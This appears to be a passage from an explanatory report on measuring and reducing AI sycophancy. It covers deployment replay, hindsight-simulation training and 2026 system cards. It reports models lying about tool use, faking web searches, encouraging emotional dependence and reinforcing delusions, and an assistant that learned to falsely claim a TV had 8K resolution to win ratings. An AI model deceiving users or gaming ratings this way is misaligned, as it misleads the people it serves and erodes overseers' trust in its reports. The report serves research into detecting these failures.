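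OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content, such as hate speech, became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, did so in seven. Across all 20 categories, replay was right 84% of the time. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour found in 10 of every 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7.

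These results are good, but replay was not clearly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Replay's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows four of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
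| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Sycophancy was not among the 20 categories, but the last two behaviours are the closest to it, and replay predicted a slight fall in both when both actually rose. The method also includes an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have caught the browser trick before GPT-5.1 introduced it. Nobody has reported whether that search would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

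The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. A separate problem is that each replayed conversation contains the earlier model's replies, so a flattering candidate might flatter users less after a more restrained model's replies than after its own. Replay also tests only one reply at a time, but simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

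OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour with exactly that frequency has a 37% chance of not appearing in a replay of 200,000 messages.

Models seldom recognise a replay as a test, which is a clear advantage. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests. Outsiders can use the method too. Using public WildChat conversations instead of private ones, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

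Anthropic tests whether a new model can recover from an earlier one's mistakes. It has the new model continue conversations from older Claude models, including some they handled badly, as if it had written the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The test was part of Anthropic's work on users' well-being and did not measure sycophancy, but a similar test could show whether a new model continues its predecessor's flattery.

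### Judging advice by its results

In its first account of the incident, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure it. The obvious measure, whether people come back, could reward the same fault, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more willing to return to the model that had taken their side. A month of data would still look good if users never found out that the advice was bad.

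In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for ratings after people know how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so a language model simulates what the user does next and what results. The person or model giving the rating sees this simulated outcome before rating the response.

The two kinds of rating depend on different expectations. If *u* is how good an outcome is for the user, then

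immediate rating = the average of *u* over the outcomes the user expects after reading the reply

hindsight rating = the average of *u* over the outcomes a simulator produces without having read the reply

Suppose *u* is 1 if the tenant moves out at no extra cost and −1 if the landlord charges for the full notice period. A reply that falsely confirms the one-week notice leaves the tenant 95% sure of moving out at no extra cost, so its immediate rating is 0.9. An honest correction means the tenant has to stay longer, and it is rated 0.2. But a simulator with access to the lease estimates a 90% chance that a tenant who leaves early will have to pay, so the false reply's hindsight rating is −0.8, and the correction is rated higher. The reply still influences what the tenant does, but making the tenant too optimistic no longer raises its rating.

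Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. Another language model played the customers and rated the assistant. When the researchers trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but customers made worse purchases. The assistant learned, for example, to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. Training on hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and purchases.

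They then had 200 people shop, each with help from one of two trained assistants. In the table, true utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
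| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used the measure in the first row would have found no meaningful difference between the two assistants or, if anything, favoured the worse one. This is the clearest experimental example of how a test like OpenAI's can fail.

The method is easiest to apply when the result of advice is clear, such as whether a product has 8K resolution. A simulator can't so easily determine whether someone should have apologised to a friend. Someone whose friendship ended after an assistant took their side might still rate the advice highly. The method would also miss any harm that comes after the simulation stops, and the model could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The participants were choosing products to meet requirements set by the researchers, so they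 had less at stake than real customers.

Its effect on sycophancy outside shopping was small. On a benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667.

### What companies report in 2026

OpenAI's system card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT has no section on sycophancy, although the company had published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 a year earlier. The closest measure in the card is emotional reliance. A model can agree with a false belief without encouraging dependence, so good results on that measure wouldn't rule out sycophancy.

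Not every new model improves in this area. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to make claims that contradicted its own knowledge. This is deference to the business that sets up the assistant rather than to the user, so a sycophancy test that only simulates users would not detect it.

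Companies' own scores are hard to compare because their prompts and graders differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same messages to models from several companies, including Google. But they designed the messages to invite agreement, so their results don't show how often models agree with users in everyday use.

OpenAI has not announced that it stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. GPT-5 launched with a router, software that chooses which model answers each message. At launch, OpenAI was still training the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The router doesn't write replies, but it could learn to send more messages to whichever model users find most agreeable. The GPT-5.6 card mentions information that users provide in its description of the training data, while the GPT-6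 Astra card mentions only "diverse datasets". Neither card's description says whether users' ratings served as rewards.
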